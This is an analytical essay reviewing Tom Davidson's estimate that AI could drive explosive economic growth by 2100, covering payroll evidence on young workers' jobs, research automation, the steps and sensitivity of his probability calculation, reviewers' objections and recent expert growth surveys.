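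Their own price index, taken alone, suggests that AI will spread widely in the coming years. Their estimates of substitution are less encouraging. These are consistent with an economy where firms have not yet reorganised enough to use AI well and where tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. They also explain why nobody can interpret the income share reliably yet. A few AI developers dominate the figures, and when other firms rent AI through the cloud, national accounts record a purchase of services instead of capital.

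A small sector can contribute substantially to total growth. Bontadini and colleagues cite a finding that software-producing industries, which make up about 6% of the American economy outside farming, contributed more than 40% of the speed-up in total factor productivity growth after 2017. Even with that speed-up, growth rates remained ordinary rather than explosive.

Spending on chips and data centres is the strongest evidence in the economic data so far that AI is about to replace labour broadly. A construction boom like this one is almost certain if AI is about to do so, but it could also happen otherwise, because investors have poured money into technologies such as railways and fibre-optic cable that changed a great deal without making growth explode. Putting the chance of such a boom without broad replacement at between a third and a half gives a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 3.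 A forecaster shouldn't count the slight rise in electricity generation as further evidence, because it probably reflects the same boom, and shouldn't apply the ratio to a probability that already relies on the growth of computing power, as Cotra's did.

### Jobs for young workers

The most detailed evidence of people losing work to AI comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

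Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 is 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%. Firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs but didn't dismiss them at a higher rate.

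Some details point to AI as a cause. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use the AI model Claude to do tasks outright. Young workers' employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it as an aid. The gap remains when the researchers leave out computing jobs or technology firms, and when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, which began rising in March 2022.

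Other details weaken the case that AI is responsible. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves one estimate of the employment gap between more and less exposed occupations, from 18 percentage points to 9. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may affect employment through education, since it is good at what people learn from books. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, 13 of which reversed that gain. The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is not distinguishable from zero, compared with 13.2 in the payroll sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap but do not claim that AI caused it.

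Evidence from other countries is weaker. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that Statistics Canada found little sign that AI explains the fall in youth hiring in Canada. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. For the United States, the European Central Bank's *AI and the US Labour Market* agrees with the payroll study that AI has had little effect on total employment so far and that there is growing evidence of harm to junior workers in exposed jobs.

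Even if AI caused the whole American gap, it would be small next to what explosive growth requires. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups, so the missing jobs come to at most 1.2% of jobs in the sample. In Davidson's model, explosive growth requires AI to take over 70% of labour's contribution.

Earlier automation also eliminated particular jobs. Nordhaus gives the example of nineteenth-century "lightning calculators", who were highly paid for adding several columns of figures at once until calculating machines replaced them. A gap confined to young workers in certain occupations fits that pattern nearly as well as it fits the start of something broader. Since AI may not have caused the gap at all, a likelihood ratio above about 1.3 would be hard to justify. The ratio would rise if the gap spread to experienced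 workers, or if firms that use AI heavily began to shrink their workforces while their output grew.

Pay data don't help show whether AI is broadly replacing labour, because replacement could push pay either way. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages rise faster and faster as growth explodes, because the few things people still do become very valuable. If machines could do everything, wages might collapse instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI, but this finding isn't clear evidence against replacement and doesn't justify any particular likelihood ratio.

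### Automated research

AI that does research could speed up its own improvement, so replacing researchers matters more than replacing the same number of other workers. Bontadini and colleagues distinguish AI replacing labour across the economy from AI replacing labour inside the industry that makes it, where developers increasingly use AI systems to build new ones. National figures mix the two together. The second kind makes AI cheaper and better for every other firm, but those firms still have to reorganise before they can use it well. Automation could therefore be far more advanced inside AI companies than income shares in the wider economy indicate.

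Even an AI company can automate much of its research before that research gets much faster. In Jones and Tonetti's formula for weak links, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (*σ*) of 0.3, doing a quarter of the work infinitely well raises output by only 13%. Doing 90% of it infinitely well raises output 2.7-fold, and 99% about sevenfold. Most of the gain therefore comes near the end, so for most of the time it took to automate fully, a laboratory would look like one where AI was just a good tool.

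The share of research that AI performs may be better evidence of replacement than the speed of research. A high share would point towards the replacement world, but it is unclear how strongly, because earlier technologies also took over large parts of technical work. Compilers took over nearly all the writing of machine code decades ago, and the number of programmers rose. Leading a project is a much larger part of a researcher's job than translating code, so an AI that led projects would be a bigger change than the compiler was. However, there is no common scale for expressing that difference as a ratio.

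In laboratory sciences, speeding up one stage can move the bottleneck to the next. If AI helps scientists come up with hypotheses faster than they can test them, untested hypotheses accumulate.

Such a backlog would be likely whether or not AI eventually automates the whole research process. If AI never learns to run experiments, the backlog stays, and research settles at a somewhat higher speed. If AI does automate the whole process, it will probably master generating ideas before laboratory work, and the backlog will grow in the meantime. The ratio for a growing backlog is therefore close to 1 for replacement within 20 years. It is lower for replacement within two or three years, since by then AI would have to be clearing the backlog instead of adding to it.

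## How the adjustments were combined into a probability

Economic data can't yet show whether AI will replace most labour, so any probability of explosive growth depends largely on judgement. Davidson published two probabilities of explosive growth by 2100. In the main text of his 2021 report, he put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time at more than 30%, and the chance that explosive growth then follows at more than one in three. Multiplying these gives more than 10%. His more detailed estimate in an appendix was about 30%. The 10% is a minimum, while the 30% is his best guess.

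He wrote that his best guess might be as low as 15% or as high as 60% on a different day.

### The steps of the calculation

Davidson considered a future with sufficiently capable AI and one without it:

1. He assumed that a "virtual worker" would be enough, meaning AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely. He expected it to lead quickly to the robots needed for physical work.
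2. He set a deadline of 2080 for this AI, because in the growth models it can take a few decades for growth to climb to 30%.
3. He put the chance of meeting the deadline at 45%.
4. If AI meets the deadline, he gave an 80% chance that it would push the economy towards explosive growth.
5. He gave a 25% chance that an unanticipated bottleneck would prevent explosive growth anyway. The chance of explosive growth given the AI is therefore 80% × 75%, or 60%.
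6. Without such AI, he gave explosive growth a 2% chance, for instance through computer emulations of human brains.

The total is 45% × 60% plus 55% × 2%, or 28%, which he rounded to 30%.

The 45% is itself a weighted average of three estimates:

| Source | Chance by 2080 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast, based on when enough computing power becomes affordable | 50% | 0.7 | 35 points |
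| Survey of AI researchers | 45% | 0.15 | 7 points |
| Davidson's earlier study of comparable technologies | 15% | 0.15 | 2 points |

Cotra's best guess for 2080 was 70%, and her low estimate was 40%. Davidson chose 50% partly because he gave less weight than she did to the cheapest ways of training such AI. The 2017 survey produced averages of about 30% or 60%, depending on how the researchers worded the question, and 45% is the midpoint.

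The 80% in step 4 started as the weight Davidson put on idea-based models, in which research drives growth in income per person. In the rival models, growth comes from accumulating machines or skills. He raised the figure to 90% because many other models also imply explosive growth once machines can replace people, then lowered it back to 80% because all the models might fail in such an economy. He did not calculate either adjustment.

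Davidson thought a slowdown was more likely than explosive growth. He assigned a probability of about 40% to growth in income per person staying below 1.5% a year, 25% to growth between 1.5% and 5%, and 8% to a long period above 5% that never becomes explosive.

The appendix also defines explosive growth more strictly than the main text. Output per person, not just total output, has to grow by more than 30% a year for more than ten years. A five-year burst at 30% would not count, although it would nearly quadruple output per person. The dates from Roodman's model and the growth multiplier model refer only to when growth first passes 30%, so they are not directly comparable with results based on the stricter definition.

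### How far the inputs can move the result

A range of 15% to 60% is wide for one forecaster, but the alternatives Davidson mentioned nearly produce it. In the table, the chance of AI by 2080 is 35% with the low estimates from Cotra's forecast and Davidson's earlier study, 58% with their best guesses, and 74% with their high estimates. Davidson used 45%. The chance that explosive growth follows is one third with the minimum from his main text, 60% with the product of his steps, and 75% with the figure he said he would have chosen without breaking the question into steps.

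| Chance of AI by 2080 | Explosive growth follows: one third | Explosive growth follows: 60% | Explosive growth follows: 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 13% | 22% | 28% |
| 45% | 16% | 28% | 35% |
| 58% | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| 74% | 25% | 45% | 56% |

Either input alone can roughly double the final probability, which also depends on the weights. If Davidson had weighted his three sources for the date of AI equally, their average would have been 37% instead of 44%, and the final probability would have been 23%.

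### What the calculation takes from the long-run record

The forecasts look like a sequence in which each adjustment corrects the one before:

| Basis for the forecast | Chance of explosive growth by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Roodman's fitted model | More than 90% |
| Growth multiplier model, which starts from actual growth | Slightly more than 50% |
| Davidson's estimate if AI can't replace workers in time | 2% |
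| Davidson's overall estimate | 28% |

Davidson did not get the 2% by reducing the 50%, and his final calculation uses neither model's date. His answer would still be 28% if Roodman's median explosion date had been 2100 instead of 2047. The work on shocks, starting rates and discounts for old data shows what the curve implies but does not affect the final number.

The long-run record also affects the calculation indirectly. Davidson favoured idea-based models partly because they explain how growth accelerated over thousands of years, and past accelerations are one reason he gave explosive growth without AI any chance. Suppose a forecaster distrusts all data from before 1800, and therefore lowers the probability of explosive growth from 80% to 60% with AI and from 2% to zero without it. The total probability then falls from 28% to 20%. It doesn't fall further because models of modern growth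 also imply explosive growth once machines can do all the work, and because the estimate of when AI will arrive comes from other sources.

### Which adjustments rested on evidence

Even a sensible adjustment can mainly reflect the forecaster's preference. Four questions help to show whether it does: Did anyone propose the adjustment before the data it explains were available? Did the forecaster apply the same standard to upward and downward adjustments? Did the forecaster report reasonable alternatives? What finding would have reversed the adjustment?

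The demographic explanation does badly on timing. By the time Kremer published his model in 1993, births in the leading economies had been falling for a century and world output had been growing more slowly than the curve for three decades. He and the economists who followed him were explaining a slowdown they already knew about. Davidson likewise built the growth multiplier model after seeing that Roodman's started from the wrong growth rate. Growth since 2019 has provided a small independent test of that correction, and it has been much closer to the starting rate in Davidson's model than to the one in Roodman's. The AI argument does best on timing, since Hanson published a version in 2001, but the event it predicts has not happened yet.

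Davidson was less consistent about standards. He stopped trusting the long-run curve for the period after 1880 because its mechanism no longer operated, but he accepted the AI argument, which relies on a mechanism that has never operated. He did allow for this by lowering his probability for the chance that AI comes too late, the models fail, or a bottleneck limits growth. He was also stricter about the assumptions behind steady growth than about the evidence for acceleration. When critics objected that 30% growth was too far outside experience, he replied that 0.3% growth had also been unprecedented around 1400, but the data barely support that milestone.

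Other choices lower the result. Davidson thought his 2080 deadline was probably too early, since he expected a virtual worker to cause explosive growth within years. He kept the 60% although his direct judgement was 75%, and he used 2% for explosive growth without AI although he thought 5–10% could be reasonable. Changing only the last two, to 75% and 5%, raises the result from 28% to just over 36%. Such caution makes sense for a minimum, like the 10% in his main text, but it biases a best guess downward.

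He reported alternatives unusually well. Readers can see his high and low estimates for the date of AI, the effect of discounting old data by different amounts, and hostile reviews of his work. The main gap is that he offered only one set of weights for his three sources for the date of AI.

Davidson's demographic explanation would be less plausible if growth in the leading economies accelerated without AI while births stayed low. The AI argument would fail if machines did nearly all work, including research, and growth stayed at a few per cent. Until machines do that much, economic data can do little to refute the argument, because the models allow a long period of partial automation with ordinary growth. Davidson did let short-run evidence count against it, though, and lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 because of Nordhaus's tests.

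The decision to give the historical curve any weight does worst on this test. The curve predicted faster growth after 1900 than occurred. Davidson attributed this to the fall in births and wrote that the "recent data is not evidence against long-run explosive models per se". But faster growth would surely have supported the models, so slower growth should count at least a little against them. His explanation would excuse the failed prediction if it had strong independent support, but falling returns to research may account for much of the slowdown. His fallback, that poorly understood accelerations in the past make another one possible, is a good reason to avoid a probability of zero, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose between 2% and 20%.

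### What the reviewers disputed

The most detailed published exchange was with Benjamin Jones, an economist who had helped build the task model of automation. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he praised the report's balance but considered 30% growth "very unlikely", without giving a probability.

Jones first objected to measuring past accelerations as ratios. A rise to 3% growth is tenfold if the earlier rate was 0.3%, a hundredfold if it was 0.03%, and infinite if it was zero. He argued that the more reliable lesson from history was that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive to the earlier rate and said he would rely on it less. But he replied that an economist in 1600 who reasoned in percentage points would have wrongly dismissed 3% growth. He also suggested counting only growth rates that societies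 had sustained while output doubled several times.

This rule excludes a starting rate of zero, but the tenfold pattern still doesn't hold. In Roodman's series, output grew about fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, a little over two doublings, at an average of 0.1% a year. Growth of 3% is thirty times that rate, and another thirtyfold rise would take growth to 90%. Jones was right that the past ratio is not a reliable guide to the size of the next jump.

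They also disagreed about what 30% growth would involve. After 25 years of it, people would be about 700 times richer, whereas Americans today are only about 100 times richer than people at the edge of starvation. Davidson pointed out that much early progress had gone into feeding more people instead of raising incomes, and that ten years at 30% would roughly equal the past century of progress. Jones then conceded that a limited period of such growth, "like a decade", was more plausible. That is close to the minimum in Davidson's definition, so they ended closer together than they began.

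Davidson proposed an easier route to a large increase. If AI let everyone consume as much as people who spend $1 million a year, average output per person would rise about a hundredfold from $10,000. Doing this in 18 years would take growth of about 30% a year. Jones answered that poor countries fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that Davidson had not explained how AI would fix these problems. He also expected people with obsolete skills or equipment to resist change. And more machines don't improve some services. For example, a larger fleet of self-driving cars may cause congestion instead of getting anyone to work sooner.

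Jones and Davidson's dispute about bottlenecks came down to the elasticity of substitution between tasks (*σ*). If AI did half of all tasks infinitely well, Jones calculated that income would rise by 50%, while Davidson calculated that it would quadruple. Davidson used a *σ* of two thirds, and with the same formula Jones's answer requires a *σ* of about 0.37. Both values fall within the usual range of estimates for capital and labour, but those estimates are upper limits for substitution between tasks, which favours Jones. At 30% annual growth, output rises by half in a year and a half and quadruples in a little over five years. So even Davidson's figure would not sustain explosive growth for the ten years his definition requires, unless AI went on to automate more tasks.

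In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Anton Korinek questioned whether GWP was the right thing to forecast, because it would leave out most of what AI systems use themselves. He imagined two islands, one of humans and one of AIs, that trade with each other. The AI economy doubles every year, but its services are only a small part of what humans buy, and its demand for energy raises the price humans pay for it. Human output then grows only modestly during an enormous technological change. Korinek considered something like this one of the central scenarios. If he is right, a low probability of explosive growth in GWP does not imply a low probability of transformative AI.

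Korinek also warned against extending economic trends that nobody fully understands. Extrapolating the growth of living things from single cells to dinosaurs in a similar way would have predicted animals tall enough to reach the Moon. He wanted Davidson to give significant weight to the possibility that neither steady nor accelerating growth continues. Davidson agreed and revised his report. In the final calculation, this possibility makes up most of the 20% chance that AI would not push the economy towards explosive growth. Korinek also agreed that past growth can't predict when transformative AI will arrive, which supports Davidson's decision to take that date from elsewhere.

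One of the other reviewers put the chance of explosive growth in output at about zero, even if AI could replace humans in every task, but gave perhaps 20% to explosive growth in productivity. He expected richer people to work less and to spend more on things they value for being slow or handmade. Replacing Davidson's 60% with zero in the calculation gives about 1%. Another reviewer found explosive growth conceivable for a few decades but not much longer. After 46 years of 30% annual growth, average output per person would be $4 billion a year, and he doubted that people would still want more. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond later judged Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's paper useful as thought experiments but limited in method.

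### The funder's question and the standard forecasts

Open Philanthropy wanted a working estimate of when transformative AI would arrive, to help it decide how much to spend on reducing the risks compared with other causes. Davidson's stated purpose was to check whether economics gave strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, which would rule out explosive growth and the kind of AI that Cotra had forecast.

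A probability of 10% is enough to say that explosive growth can't be ruled out, but it doesn't support Cotra's figure of 80% by 2100. Davidson's best guess of 30% is also well below hers. His total isn't an independent check on her forecast, because her forecast supplies 35 of the 44 percentage points in his estimate of when AI will arrive. Only his 60% chance that explosive growth follows is a separate assessment of the economics.

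The calculation may also count some doubts twice. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, so her forecast arguably already includes doubts about whether capable AI would speed up the economy. Davidson treated her forecast as a forecast of when AI could do the work, then multiplied by 60% to account for the same doubts. If her figures already include them, his total is too low.

Davidson examined the models that economists use to project output to 2100, including those behind climate forecasts. They typically use data only from 1900 onwards, and most assume that technology will keep improving at a constant percentage rate. In their forecasts, income per person usually grows by around 1–2% a year. Because these models assume constant progress, their forecasts add no evidence for steady growth beyond the raw data.

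Economists adopted the assumption of steady growth after observing a long period of it, which counts against the assumption. It is also inconsistent about structural change. Leaving out data from before 1900 makes sense if the economy worked differently then. But if twentieth-century growth depended on an expanding population of researchers, which Davidson thought about 75% likely, the economy will also work differently in a century when population levels off. Trying different constant growth rates doesn't address this, because every version still assumes that growth stays steady.

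The steady forecast has been more accurate than the hyperbolic curve for decades, and a sustained rise in frontier growth would clearly count against it. But it is less reliable at turning points. In 1700, a forecaster extending the average of the previous two centuries would have projected world growth of 0.19% a year, but actual growth averaged 2.1% between 1870 and 1913. Davidson concluded that the standard models are suitable for a century that resembles the last one but can't be used to estimate how likely a break is. A forecaster who uses them to put the probability of explosive growth far below 1% is therefore relying on judgement as much as Davidson did.

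### Growth forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The survey by Karger and colleagues comes closest to testing Davidson's 60%, because it separates AI progress from its economic effects. In its "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, and an ability counts only if it is as cheap and reliable as human work is now. Respondents were told that regulation, social norms or integration problems could still delay the use of such abilities. The table gives median forecasts of annual US growth over the five years to 2050.

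| Group | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Practised forecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

All four groups expected rapid AI progress to raise growth, but none forecast growth near 30%. The typical economist gave growth above 7% at most a 10% chance, even with AI that capable. If the chance that explosive growth follows is 10% instead of 60%, Davidson's calculation gives about 6%. The result should be lower still, because 30% growth is far above 7%.

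The comparison is imperfect because Karger and colleagues asked about the United States around 2050, while Davidson's forecast covers the whole world until 2100. An economist could expect explosive growth in the 2070s without contradicting either answer. Karger and colleagues also didn't ask for the probability of 30% growth. When they pooled the answers to show the full range of opinion, they capped growth at 10%, although some AI specialists had forecast much more. The pooled results therefore can't show how likely anyone thought explosive growth was.

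Of 4,866 experts invited, 147 (3%) completed the survey. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the responses to correct for this. Respondents could win prizes for well-reasoned answers but not for accurate ones. Open Philanthropy funded both this survey and Davidson's report, but the survey's results are much less favourable to explosive growth, which suggests that the funder's interest didn't determine them.

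The economists' written reasons were mostly about delay. Karger and colleagues report that some pointed to the decades between the spread of electricity, cars or personal computers and the resulting gains in productivity. Others cited the years needed to build power plants and data centres, or expected people to leave the workforce. These are good reasons to expect a lag after 2030, but weaker reasons to expect growth of only 3.5% two decades later, unless some essential tasks still need people.

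Other recent estimates, which Karger and colleagues collected, range even more widely because they concern different kinds of AI:

- The Penn Wharton Budget Model, in 2025, had AI making US output just 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075.
- The OECD estimated in 2025 that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it.
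- In a 2024 model by Korinek of an economy with AI that can do nearly all work, productivity growth could exceed 18% a year.
- Karger and colleagues read Erdil and Besiroglu's roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 as conditional on AI that can broadly substitute for labour. On that reading, the figure is close to Davidson's 60%.

Opinions about the date of such AI have moved more than opinions about its effects. In a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2024, the median date for AI outperforming humans at all tasks was 2047. Davidson had used 45% by 2080 from the earlier survey. Economists now give the rapid scenario a 14% chance by 2030. Raising the chance of sufficient AI by 2080 from 45% to 90%, while keeping Davidson's other figures, would put the chance of explosive growth at 54%. If the chance that explosive growth follows such AI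 were only 10%, the result would be 9%. As such AI becomes more likely, the forecast depends more on how it would affect growth, and no economy has yet had AI that can do nearly all work.
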